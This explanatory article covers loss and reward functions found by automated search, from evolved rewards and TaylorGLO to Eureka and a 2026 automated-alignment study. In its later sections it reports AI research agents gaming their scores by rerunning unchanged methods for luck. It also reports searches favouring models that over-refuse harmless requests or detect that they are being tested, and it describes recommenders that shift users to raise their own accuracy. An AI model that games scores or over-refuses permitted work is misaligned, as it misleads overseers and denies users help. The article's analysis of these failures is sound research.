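# Loss functions found by automated search: specifying, inspecting and verifying a training objective no one wrote by hand

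## What a loss function does, and what changes when a search writes it

In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that turns a model's outputs on training data into one number, which training lowers. For a program that sorts photographs, the number might rise as the program gives less probability to the correct labels. People usually derive such formulas by hand, from statistics or from a description of the task. Since about 2018, researchers have also found them by automated search, in which a computer generates candidate formulas, trains a model on each, and keeps the candidates whose models score best. A training objective found this way is a discovered objective. It may train better models than the formula it replaces, but it lacks the reasoning that would normally explain its form.

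### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as $\theta$. For a loss $L(\theta)$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, weight by weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way, then recomputes the gradient and steps again:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

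Here $\eta$ is the step size. The update uses only the gradient of the loss, not its value, so two losses that agree on the best possible model can still produce different trained models. Raymond (2024), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on one small synthetic problem with five hand-written losses and got five different fitted curves. The formulas partly explain why. Squared error, $e^2$, has slope $2e$, so a data point far from the prediction has a large effect on the weights. The Geman-McClure loss is $e^2/(\delta+e^2)$, where the user sets the constant $\delta$. Its slope shrinks towards zero for large errors, so the same point has almost no effect.

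Reinforcement learning has no list of correct outputs. An agent acts in an environment by following a policy, a rule that maps each state of the environment to an action or to probabilities over actions. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less: $R=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Programmers can seldom differentiate the environment, so many algorithms minimize a substitute loss. The simplest is $-R\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. Minimizing it makes the actions of high-return episodes more likely. So even before anyone automated the choice of loss, the loss that training minimized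 in reinforcement learning was different from the expected return that people wanted to maximize.

### Cross-entropy, a loss with a derivation

The usual loss for classification shows what a hand derivation buys. Suppose a classifier gives every possible label $y$ of an input $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the training set holds $n$ independent labelled examples. Maximum likelihood is the principle of choosing the weights under which the observed labels are most probable:

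$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

$$=\arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

$$=\arg\min_\theta\; -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The quantity in the last line is the cross-entropy loss. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge treat the textbook phrase "softmax cross-entropy loss with onehot coding" as a long-winded way to describe fitting the simplest model of discrete outcomes by maximum likelihood.

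From the derivation, the user knows which prediction minimises the loss. Take a group of photographs that look alike to the model, of which 70% show cats. If the model assigns probability $q$ to "cat", its expected loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at exactly $q=0.7$ (about 0.61, against 0.76 for the overconfident answer $q=0.9$). SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Information Theory for Machine Learning* show that, in general, minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical.

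It also gives a reason for every term. The logarithms are summed because the examples are assumed to be independent, and the minus sign is there because training, by convention, minimizes the loss. An engineer whose examples are neighbouring frames of the same video therefore knows that the step justifying the sum has failed.

Cross-entropy still differs from the goal. Someone who wants few mistakes cares about the error rate, the share of examples that the model gets wrong. But gradient descent can't train on the error rate, because it is flat almost everywhere as a function of the weights and its gradient there is zero. Raymond plots both for a simple classifier and finds that they have different best parameter values. Designers accept this mismatch so that they have a loss they can train on, and because cross-entropy has a derivation, they can explain how it differs from the goal.

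### Two nested loops

A search puts a second optimisation on top of the first. Let $\phi$ stand for whatever fixes the candidate loss: a few coefficients, the weights of a second network, or a piece of source code. The inner loop is an ordinary training run on the loss $L_\phi$. The outer loop compares the trained models by a score $M$, the meta-objective, and looks for the $\phi$ whose model scores highest:

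$$\text{inner loop:}\quad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta L_\phi(\theta)$$

$$\text{outer loop:}\quad \phi^*=\arg\max_\phi M(\theta^*(\phi))$$

The first line is an idealisation, since few searches have enough compute to train every candidate to its minimum. In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019) searched for losses for recognising handwritten digits and scored each candidate after 2,000 training steps, a tenth of the number used in their final comparisons. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) replace the minimum with a procedure, written Train, that takes an algorithm, an environment and a random seed and outputs a policy. This notation is more accurate because the outer loop selects a formula that works well with a particular training procedure, including its step count and network. A different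 procedure might have led to a different formula.

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft et al., 2018), for example, $\phi$ is the weights of a small network that takes in an agent's recent experience and outputs a loss. In each round of the outer loop, the program makes many copies of $\phi$ and adds random noise to each. Workers then train fresh policies with the altered losses on randomly drawn tasks, and each worker reports only the final return its policy earns. The program shifts $\phi$ towards the noise that went with high returns. It uses trial and error because the final return is not an explicit function of $\phi$. In most of the paper's tasks, the loss network does not take rewards as an input, so rewards affect training only through the outer loop's choice of $\phi$.

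Every evaluation of $M$ requires a training run. Li and colleagues estimate that evaluating 230 candidates in full would take about 1,330 GPU hours, which they cut to about 87 hours by screening most candidates on short runs.

In the outer formula, $\phi$ appears only through the trained weights, which is the most important point for anyone who must judge the result. $L_\phi$ therefore needs neither a known minimiser nor a reason for each term. It need not even fall as predictions improve, and Baikal, the loss that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen found for classifying digits, does not fall steadily. Ten networks trained with Baikal still averaged 99.33% accuracy on test images, compared with 98.99% for ten trained with cross-entropy. Their explanation is that the loss keeps a network from becoming too confident, but they worked this out after the search had produced the formula.

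### Four things that a derivation holds together

People who train on cross-entropy often talk about "the objective" as a single thing. This usually causes no problems, because the derivation ties the formula to a stated aim. When a search produces the loss, we need to distinguish four things.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) uses a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should eat as much as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Every step without hunger adds one point to the agent's fitness. The obvious reward is that same point. Niekum instead used a search to write the reward. The search ranked each candidate by the fitness that agents accumulated when they learned from it.

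| | Grid world (Niekum) | Digit recognition (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | An agent that eats as much as it can | Correct reading of handwritten digits |
| Meta-objective | Steps without hunger, over many random layouts | Accuracy on held-out images after 2,000 training steps |
| Discovered objective | An evolved reward, computed from hunger, thirst and, in one version, position | The Baikal loss |
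| What the trained model comes to do | The agent's movements in the grid | The labels the network gives to new images |

The evolved reward only has to produce agents that achieve high fitness, so it can differ from the fitness score itself. A reward that also takes thirst into account can produce fitter agents than one that rewards only eating.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual names for two of the possible mismatches. Outer alignment fails when the training objective differs from what its designers intend. Inner alignment fails when the trained model pursues a goal that differs from the objective it was trained on. In the paper's example of an inner failure, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same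 reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may competently head for a red object instead of a door.

Strictly, inner alignment applies only to models that have a goal, meaning they search internally among plans or outputs for ones that score well on some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues do not think image classifiers generally do this. The last row of the table therefore covers more than inner alignment, because a digit classifier can turn out badly without pursuing a goal.

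Their account also assumes that programmers specify the training objective directly. They mention processes that optimise the training method itself but treat them as a separate matter. In the two-loop picture, the training objective is $L_\phi$, which no one specified. This leaves two gaps between the goal and the training objective. The first is between the goal and the meta-objective, which people write, and the second is between the meta-objective and $L_\phi$, which the search finds. It is open to dispute whether outer alignment places any requirement on $L_\phi$ itself or only on the score used to select it.

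A discovered objective is easy to confuse with a reward model because both are learned. A reward model is a network fitted to human judgements, such as records of which of two answers a reader preferred. Its output represents a judgement that someone could have given, so an engineer can check it against fresh judgements without training anything else. A discovered objective has no such target. There is no data on what value Baikal should take for a given image, and the evidence for the formula is that networks trained on it did well. A search may also use a reward model's scores as its meta-objective, so the two can occur together. The word "reward" can refer to either one. Niekum's evolved reward is a discovered objective, because the search kept it for the fitness it produced and never compared it with anyone's opinion of the agent's moves.

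### From evolved rewards to evolved algorithms

Searches for rewards came before searches for losses. Niekum replaced an earlier brute-force search through a small set of candidate rewards with genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs and creates new ones by mutation and recombination. In the fuller journal version, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector wrote that such a search should help most in varied environments, in environments that change over time, and for agents with short lives.

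*Evolved Policy Gradients*, by Houthooft and colleagues, moved the search from the reward to the loss in 2018. Its losses were evolved neural networks, and on several simulated robots with randomised bodies or targets they trained agents faster than a standard policy-gradient method did. A year later, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen applied evolution to classification, using short algebraic expressions that a person can read. One of these, Baikal, was found on images of digits and also beat cross-entropy on small colour photographs.

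Later searches used language models to write the losses. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) repeatedly prompted a language model for new losses as code, each time showing it the scores of earlier attempts. These losses train other language models on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The best of them, DiscoPOP, blends two familiar curves, the logistic and the exponential. Lu and colleagues ran their search directly on the final task. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that takes less compute, searching on simulated robots and then applying the resulting loss to language models.

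By 2026, searches covered whole reinforcement-learning algorithms. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, barred their language models from using several textbook mechanisms, hoping to force something new. The two best algorithms were competitive on many tasks but well behind on others, and Sygkounas and colleagues consider them new combinations of existing mechanisms. Li and colleagues let a language model edit working implementations of three standard algorithms, and report gains on all 26 task-algorithm pairs they tried. In 16 of the 17 winning programs for SAC, one of the three algorithms, the search had replaced squared error with a loss that, like Geman-McClure, is less sensitive to outliers.

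The gains depend heavily on the starting code. On nine simulated movement tasks, the median improvement was about 20% when the search began from the team's own version of SAC, and 2.6% when it began from stronger public implementations.

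## Deciding what the search should reward

An engineer who commissions a discovered objective does not write the loss, but still has to write the meta-objective, and the search can ignore whatever the meta-objective leaves out. For a typical search, the score of a candidate $\phi$ is

$$M(\phi)=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_k\big(\theta_T(\phi;k,i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_T(\phi;k,i)$ denotes the model's weights after $T$ steps of training on task $k$ with random seed $i$, and $s_k$ denotes the trained model's score on that task. The engineer chooses the score, the tasks, the training length $T$, the number of runs $n$ and the task weights $w_k$. A bad choice changes the loss that the search finds. Someone who derives a loss by hand makes similar choices when testing it, but a bad choice there only makes the test misleading.

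### Why the best reward differs from the score

If designers can measure what they want, it seems natural to train on that measurement. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a different reward can serve them better. They defined the optimal reward for a learning agent $A$ as

$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h(A,r,E))\big]$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is the full history of the agent learning in $E$ from reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. $F$ is the meta-objective, and the agent never receives it.

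Their first experiment uses the grid with food and water that Niekum later searched by genetic programming, in which only steps without hunger add to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each a table of four numbers. The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward for every action in every state, and they lived for 75,000 steps. The best table was:

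| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst in a hungry agent. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. Under some other rewards, agents were far less thirsty but ate too rarely.

The learner's limits explain this. With unlimited experience, Q-learning approaches the best policy for its reward, so an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink as well. But in a finite life, that agent gets a signal only after it happens to drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns. A thirst penalty gives it a signal as soon as it drinks. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest reward, positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly partly because it had no negative values to encourage exploration.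 The agent's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores more.

The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. A fed agent gets twice as much reward when it is thirsty as when it is not, but this probably doesn't mean that thirst is useful after a meal. Agents are so rarely in either fed state that these two values had little effect on which reward function the search selected.

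Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when agents are limited in achieving their goals, the designer can benefit from giving them goals that differ from the designer's own. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they treat the choice of those goals as an optimisation problem. A discovered reward therefore partly corrects for one learner's weaknesses, so changing the learner is a reason to repeat the search. Reward-shaping theory identifies terms that can be added to a reward without changing the best policy, but scoring a search only on fitness does not restrict it to those terms.

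### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the table of numbers with arbitrary code. It gave the language model GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a short description of the task, and asked for reward functions. In each round GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates, and the program trained a policy on each. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a record of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Five separate runs of five rounds each produced up to 400 candidates per task.

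The training record matters because a final score doesn't show why a reward worked. In one search for a running humanoid, the reward was the exponential of forward speed plus the exponential of torso height. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 then wrote a reward that rebalanced the two terms and added one for saving energy, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues tested the search without these records on nine tasks, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%.

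Ma and colleagues compared the discovered rewards with rewards that reinforcement-learning researchers had written for the same 29 tasks. They report that the discovered rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of tasks, but that figure seems to include ties. Their breakdown counts all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other as better than or on a par with the human reward, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The average normalised improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is training directly on the fitness function and 1 is training on the human reward. A few tasks had extreme scores, so they limited each task's score to the range 0 to 3 before averaging.

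Ma and colleagues also measured how far the discovered rewards agreed with the human ones, by computing both for every step of a training run and correlating them. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the agent trained on the discovered reward did much better than the one trained on the human reward. They take this as a sign of new design principles. Two rewards can score individual steps differently and still favour the same behaviour, so weak correlation is not alarming in itself. But the same pattern would appear if a reward exploited something the fitness function fails to measure.

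The humanoid shows such a gap, because its fitness function measures forward speed and not how the robot runs. In a second version, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with comments typed by a person watching the robot. They showed 20 people videos of both robots, and a large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran somewhat slower but with a steadier gait.

### Which tasks the score covers

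A search fits the reward to whatever is constant across its tasks. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, food sits in closed boxes and escapes soon after the agent opens one. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalised a hungry agent less when a box opened (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so agents learned to open boxes long before there was anything to eat. Learning this early was useful because boxes eventually held food in every environment the search sampled. The meta-objective did not constrain the reward's effect in a world where boxes held something harmful.

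Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured how poorly a search's results can generalize when it rewards too narrow a target. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each candidate was a complete training program, with its own loss and data, that ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents normally had to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once, but for hidden instructions, Chen and colleagues also ran a search scored on a single benchmark. The winning candidate closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks not used in the search, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed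 2.0% of it on the other.

The results carried over better when each search used several benchmarks. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had hidden from the agents.

### How long to train before scoring

Raymond, Chen and colleagues note in *Online Loss Function Learning* (2023) that evolutionary searches typically try 25 to 100 losses in each of 25 to 100 rounds, and so stop each training run after 1,000 steps or fewer. Gradient-based searches have to keep in memory every inner training step they differentiate through, and often use only one or a few steps.

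Scoring a loss after only a few training steps causes short-horizon bias, in which the search selects for early progress regardless of later performance. Suppose one loss brings the error rate down to 40% after 100 steps and levels off at 10%, while another is still at 60% after 100 steps but ends at 5%. A search that scores losses at step 100 would keep the first.

Raymond and colleagues try to avoid this by never fixing the loss. Their loss $L_\phi$ is a small neural network, and they update it after every step of the model's own training:

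$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\phi_t}(\theta_t)$$

$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\eta\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

The first line is ordinary training with step size $\alpha$. In the second, $L_{\text{task}}$ is a familiar loss such as cross-entropy, measured on a fresh batch of examples, and it serves as the meta-objective. The learned loss affects it only through the step the model has just taken, so the chain rule gives

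$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{t+1})=-\alpha\,\nabla_\phi\big[\,g\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\phi_t}(\theta_t)\,\big],\qquad g=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

with $g$ held constant. Each update of $\phi$ therefore increases the overlap between the learned loss's gradient and the task loss's gradient. In other words, it changes the learned loss so that the last step would have lowered cross-entropy by more.

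This prevents a loss that suits the start of training from staying in use until the end. Raymond and colleagues report that their method consistently beat both cross-entropy and losses learned in advance. But each update is still judged only by its effect one step ahead, so the search doesn't reward a change that slows progress now but improves the result a thousand steps later. The engineer also has no fixed formula to examine before training, because the loss is different at every step.

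A longer horizon also carries a risk, because it gives candidates more ways to raise the score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a content recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting people, or because its recommendations make people easier to predict. The paper calls the second effect auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" when the learner does not act on it, but a change to the learning algorithm or the training regime may reveal it.

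Adding an outer loop can be such a change. On day $t$ the inner loop lowers the prediction error on that day's users, $\ell(\theta_t,u_t)$, and the gradient treats the users $u_t$ as fixed, so no update favours a recommendation for its effect on tomorrow's users. An outer loop that scores candidates on a month of accuracy, $\sum_t a(\theta_t,u_t)$, includes that effect, because $u_t$ depends on what the system has already shown. Suppose one candidate predicts 70% of clicks correctly throughout, while another starts at 68% but narrows its users' tastes until it reaches 80%. The search would keep the first if it scored them after one day and the second if it scored them after a month, even though nobody intended the system to change its users. The engineer can remove this incentive by scoring each finished model on users it has never served.

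### How many runs, and with what weights

Training the same candidate twice gives two different scores, so a search that uses one run per candidate partly selects for luck. Ma and colleagues scored each candidate on one run, then retrained the final reward five times. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues exploited this noise. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of an unchanged method that might score higher by chance.

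How benchmark scores are combined determines which failures the search can trade for which gains. Chen and colleagues compute the fraction of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark, then take the geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so gains on some benchmarks can't make up for a complete failure on another.

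This rule became too strict when they scored ten kinds of failure together, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Most of the ten were already close to safe, so a single one left unimproved would have wiped out the whole score. They changed the formula to

$$\frac{|I|}{10}\Big(\prod_{i\in I}c_i\Big)^{1/|I|}$$

where $c_i$ is the fraction of the gap closed on failure $i$ and $I$ is the set of failures that the method improves. A method that improves only one failure scores at most a tenth of that improvement.

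The formula can give a method a higher score for making a failure slightly worse than for slightly improving it. Suppose a method closes half the gap on nine failures. If it makes the tenth slightly worse, the tenth drops out of $I$ and the score is $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. If it instead closes 1% of the gap on the tenth, the score falls to about 0.34. The method has to close about 17% of that gap before improving the tenth failure raises the score above 0.45. A separate rule rejected methods that made any failure significantly worse, but it allowed small losses. This hardly affected the outcome on the smaller of the two models, where nine of the ten best permitted methods improved all ten failures. Still, an engineer can find this kind of problem with simple arithmetic before the search starts.

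Limits on side effects need the same check. In the ten main searches, Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's. Each test had only a few hundred questions, so a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points to trigger the rule. All ten winning methods passed, but they all scored lower than the original model at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

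### Scores from a learned judge

Many qualities people want from a language model can't be checked against an answer key, so a second language model scores them. In the ten-failure searches, the score came from Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds adversarial conversations with the model being tested and a judge rates the harm in the tested model's replies. Each candidate went through 548 such conversations.

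A model can satisfy a judge of harm by doing very little. Chen and colleagues anticipated several versions of this problem and set a limit on each. They rejected models that produced babble, because a judge would find nothing harmful in it. They also rejected models that detected they were being tested and models that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did.

The third limit, on over-refusal, accounted for most of the rejections. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.02, while the best permitted one reached 21.61. The higher-scoring method was better on nine of the ten failures but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that search and was the only reason for 63 of them. On the larger model, it contributed to 84 of 90 rejections, and the four highest-scoring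 methods had also lost some ability at school arithmetic.

The judge correctly rated refusals as less harmful than harmful answers, but the score omitted helpfulness, and on both models the search produced methods that benefited from this omission. If Chen and colleagues had not thought of over-refusal beforehand, they would have selected the method that scored 48.02 and reported a higher number. Their limit on over-refusal also depends on a judge, because the over-refusal rating comes from the same audits. The winner on the larger model met that limit by 0.001, a margin well within the noise.

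Another comparison suggests that a benchmark score can keep rising after the behaviour has stopped improving. For two kinds of failure, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from the bottom, middle and top of the benchmark ranking. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On hidden instructions, the middle of the ranking likewise showed nearly all of the improvement. Four methods for each failure are too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

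### Whether the alignment search changed losses or data

The study by Chen and colleagues is the closest example here of a search scored on alignment itself. In the main runs the agents could change both the loss and the data, and they changed both. Most of the losses were established ones. Of the 1,601 methods, 56% used ordinary supervised training and 28% used losses for preference pairs, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The agents often added a standard extra term, most commonly one that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

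Some winning methods do not use a new loss. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap with plain cross-entropy on the answer text. Its new element is the training set, which contains pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. An engineer who read only the loss would not learn why the method works.

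For flattery, Chen and colleagues tested which part mattered by restricting what the agents could change:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, public data unaltered | 6.0% |
| Cross-entropy, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Cross-entropy plus a term tying outputs to a frozen copy of the model, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| No restriction on method | 26.4% |

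Here the loss made more difference than the data. But each row is one search on one small model, and the figures come from the same benchmarks the agents were optimising for.

In the study's most striking result, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Chen and colleagues allowed the agent only to write training data, so the loss did not change. In about 60 hours, the agent used some 2,400 examples to raise the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The result supports automated alignment work in general, but it is not evidence that a search can find a better loss for models of that size.

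Chen and colleagues also limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) covers work outside that limit, where tasks are vague and hard to supervise. It focuses on the risk that research will look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. If their judgements supply the meta-objective, the search will favour objectives whose faults the judges can't see.

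## Choosing what form of objective the search may produce

After settling the meta-objective, the engineer has to decide what form a candidate loss may take. So far $\phi$ has stood for anything that specifies a loss. In practice it is usually a formula, the coefficients of a polynomial, the weights of a neural network, or program code. The choice limits which losses the search can reach, how the outer loop can improve on a candidate, and how much anyone can learn by reading the result.

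### Formulas stored as trees

A computer can store a formula as a tree. The leaves hold inputs and constants, and every other node holds an operation on the nodes below it. For example, squared error, $(y-f)^2$, where $y$ is the label and $f$ is the model's output, is a "square" node above a "subtract" node whose leaves are $y$ and $f$.

Genetic programming searches over such trees. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts with 25 random trees built from twelve operations, the label, the prediction and the constants +1 and −1. The program scores each tree and picks parents through small tournaments. It then forms the next 25 trees, mostly by swapping branches between two parents (a rate of 70%) or changing part of one parent (25%), and carries the best few over unchanged. It does this 50 times.

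Random trees are often useless as losses because they leave out the label or the prediction. More than half did in the first few generations, so the program replaced a leaf in each of these trees with a node that uses both. Raymond and colleagues also redefined operations that can crash a training run. Their "division" of $x_1$ by $x_2$ computes $x_1/\sqrt{1+x_2^2}$, which never divides by zero but ignores the sign of $x_2$. Readers need to know about such substitutions to interpret an evolved formula correctly.

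A small edit to a tree can greatly change the loss it represents. If a mutation replaces "square" with "square root" in the tree for squared error, the loss gets flatter as errors grow instead of steeper. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, give this sensitivity as a reason for abandoning the tree search that had found the Baikal loss.

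Noisy scores can also keep a formula in the population indefinitely after it scores well once by luck. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a remedy from searches for reinforcement-learning losses. Each round, the program removes the oldest formula instead of the worst, so a formula lasts only if it keeps scoring well when the program trains with it again.

The advantage of a tree is that a person can read it. One loss that Raymond and colleagues evolved for predicting numbers is $(f-\min(\max(y,-1),1))^2$. This is squared error with the label clipped to the range −1 to 1, so an outlier with label 5 has the same effect as an example with label 1.

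### Polynomials with a fixed number of coefficients

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen replaced the tree with a polynomial, in a method they call TaylorGLO. Their loss depends on two variables for each class: $y_i$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p_i$, the probability that the model gives to that class. A third-order polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and two more numbers, $a$ and $b$, set the point around which it is written, making 12 parameters. Four of the terms don't contain $p_i$, so they have no effect on training. Dropping them leaves eight parameters:

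$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_1v_i+c_2v_i^2+c_3v_i^3+c_4u_iv_i+c_5u_iv_i^2+c_6u_i^2v_i\big]$$

Here $u_i=y_i-a$, $v_i=p_i-b$, and $n$ is the number of classes.

Every candidate is now a list of eight numbers, and nearby lists give similar losses, so the search can use CMA-ES, a method that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the lists. In each generation, the program draws 20 or 28 lists, trains a network briefly on each loss, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best lists and stretches it in the directions that produced improvements. On handwritten digits, the search found good losses within 20 generations, and no training run became unstable.

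The polynomial form that makes TaylorGLO stable also prevents it from producing cross-entropy, the only loss here with a full derivation. A polynomial's slope is bounded for probabilities between 0 and 1, whereas the slope of cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches 0. TaylorGLO's losses can still outperform cross-entropy. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report test accuracy of 99.51% on digits, compared with 98.99% for cross-entropy. On small colour photographs, switching from cross-entropy to a TaylorGLO loss raised one network's accuracy from 89.65% to 92.71%, but the two losses did about equally well with one of the two wide networks tested.

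Since $y_i$ is always 0 or 1, the eight numbers define two cubic curves, one for the correct class and one shared by all the wrong classes. An engineer can plot both in a minute and see where each rises and falls.

### Neural networks and two ways to search their weights

A neural network can also serve as the loss. In ML3, as Raymond and colleagues describe it, this network has two hidden layers of 50 units each. The loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* takes in much more information: the agent's recent states and actions, the probabilities of its actions, and the contents of a small memory that the loss can update through its own gradients.

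These networks have too many weights for random edits to work well, so the search needs to know in which direction to change them. One way to find out is to differentiate through the inner loop. The program trains a model for $K$ steps, treating each new set of weights as a function of $\phi$, and measures an ordinary task loss at the end. It then applies the chain rule back through all the steps. Writing $J_k$ for the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to $\phi$,

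$$J_{k+1}=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2_\theta L_\phi\big)J_k-\alpha\,\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta L_\phi,\qquad J_0=0$$

The online method in the previous section is the case $K=1$.

Memory use grows in proportion to $K$. For a model with ten million weights at four bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 40 megabytes, so storing a copy for each of a thousand steps takes 40 gigabytes, before counting anything else. The values in $J_k$ can also become very large or very small, because each step multiplies $J_k$ by the matrix in brackets. Over a thousand steps, a factor of 1.01 per step compounds to about 21,000, and a factor of 0.99 compounds to about 0.00004.

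Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers usually cut the unrolled sequence short to avoid this, which biases the gradient. This is another source of the short-horizon bias described earlier. Raymond and colleagues found that one step was usually enough in their own experiments, and their one-step ML3 searches each took under 40 minutes. MetaGenRL, which learns a neural loss for reinforcement learning, also uses gradients in its outer loop.

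*Evolved Policy Gradients* instead uses evolution strategies, the search by random noise described earlier, which never looks inside the inner loop. If $F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon_i)$ is the score of the model trained with the $i$-th of $n$ noise vectors, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, the gradient estimate is

$$\nabla_\phi F\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

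Suppose $\phi$ is the single number 2, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the two noise values are +1 and −1. The program trains one model with $\phi=2.1$, which scores 70, and one with $\phi=1.9$, which scores 66. The estimate is $(70-66)/(2\times0.1)=20$, so the program raises $\phi$.

This takes no more memory than ordinary training, works for an inner loop of any length, and doesn't require a differentiable score. But each update requires $n$ training runs, and the estimate is noisy. *Evolved Policy Gradients* averages the score of each altered loss over several tasks, so that a loss doesn't score well just because its tasks were easy. Early in the search, the agents train mostly on a standard hand-written loss, which the method phases out as the learned one improves.

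A reader can learn almost nothing from the weights themselves. If a loss takes only a prediction and a label as inputs, the reader can at least plot it, but the loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* has no single curve to plot because its slope for one action depends on what the agent did before.

### Evolving a formula and then tuning it

Genetic programming is good at finding the structure of a formula but poor at setting its constants. EvoMAL, the full method of Raymond and colleagues, evolves the structure and sets the constants by gradient. It treats each new tree as follows:

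1. It looks the tree up in an archive. About 10% of trees are repeats and reuse the earlier score.
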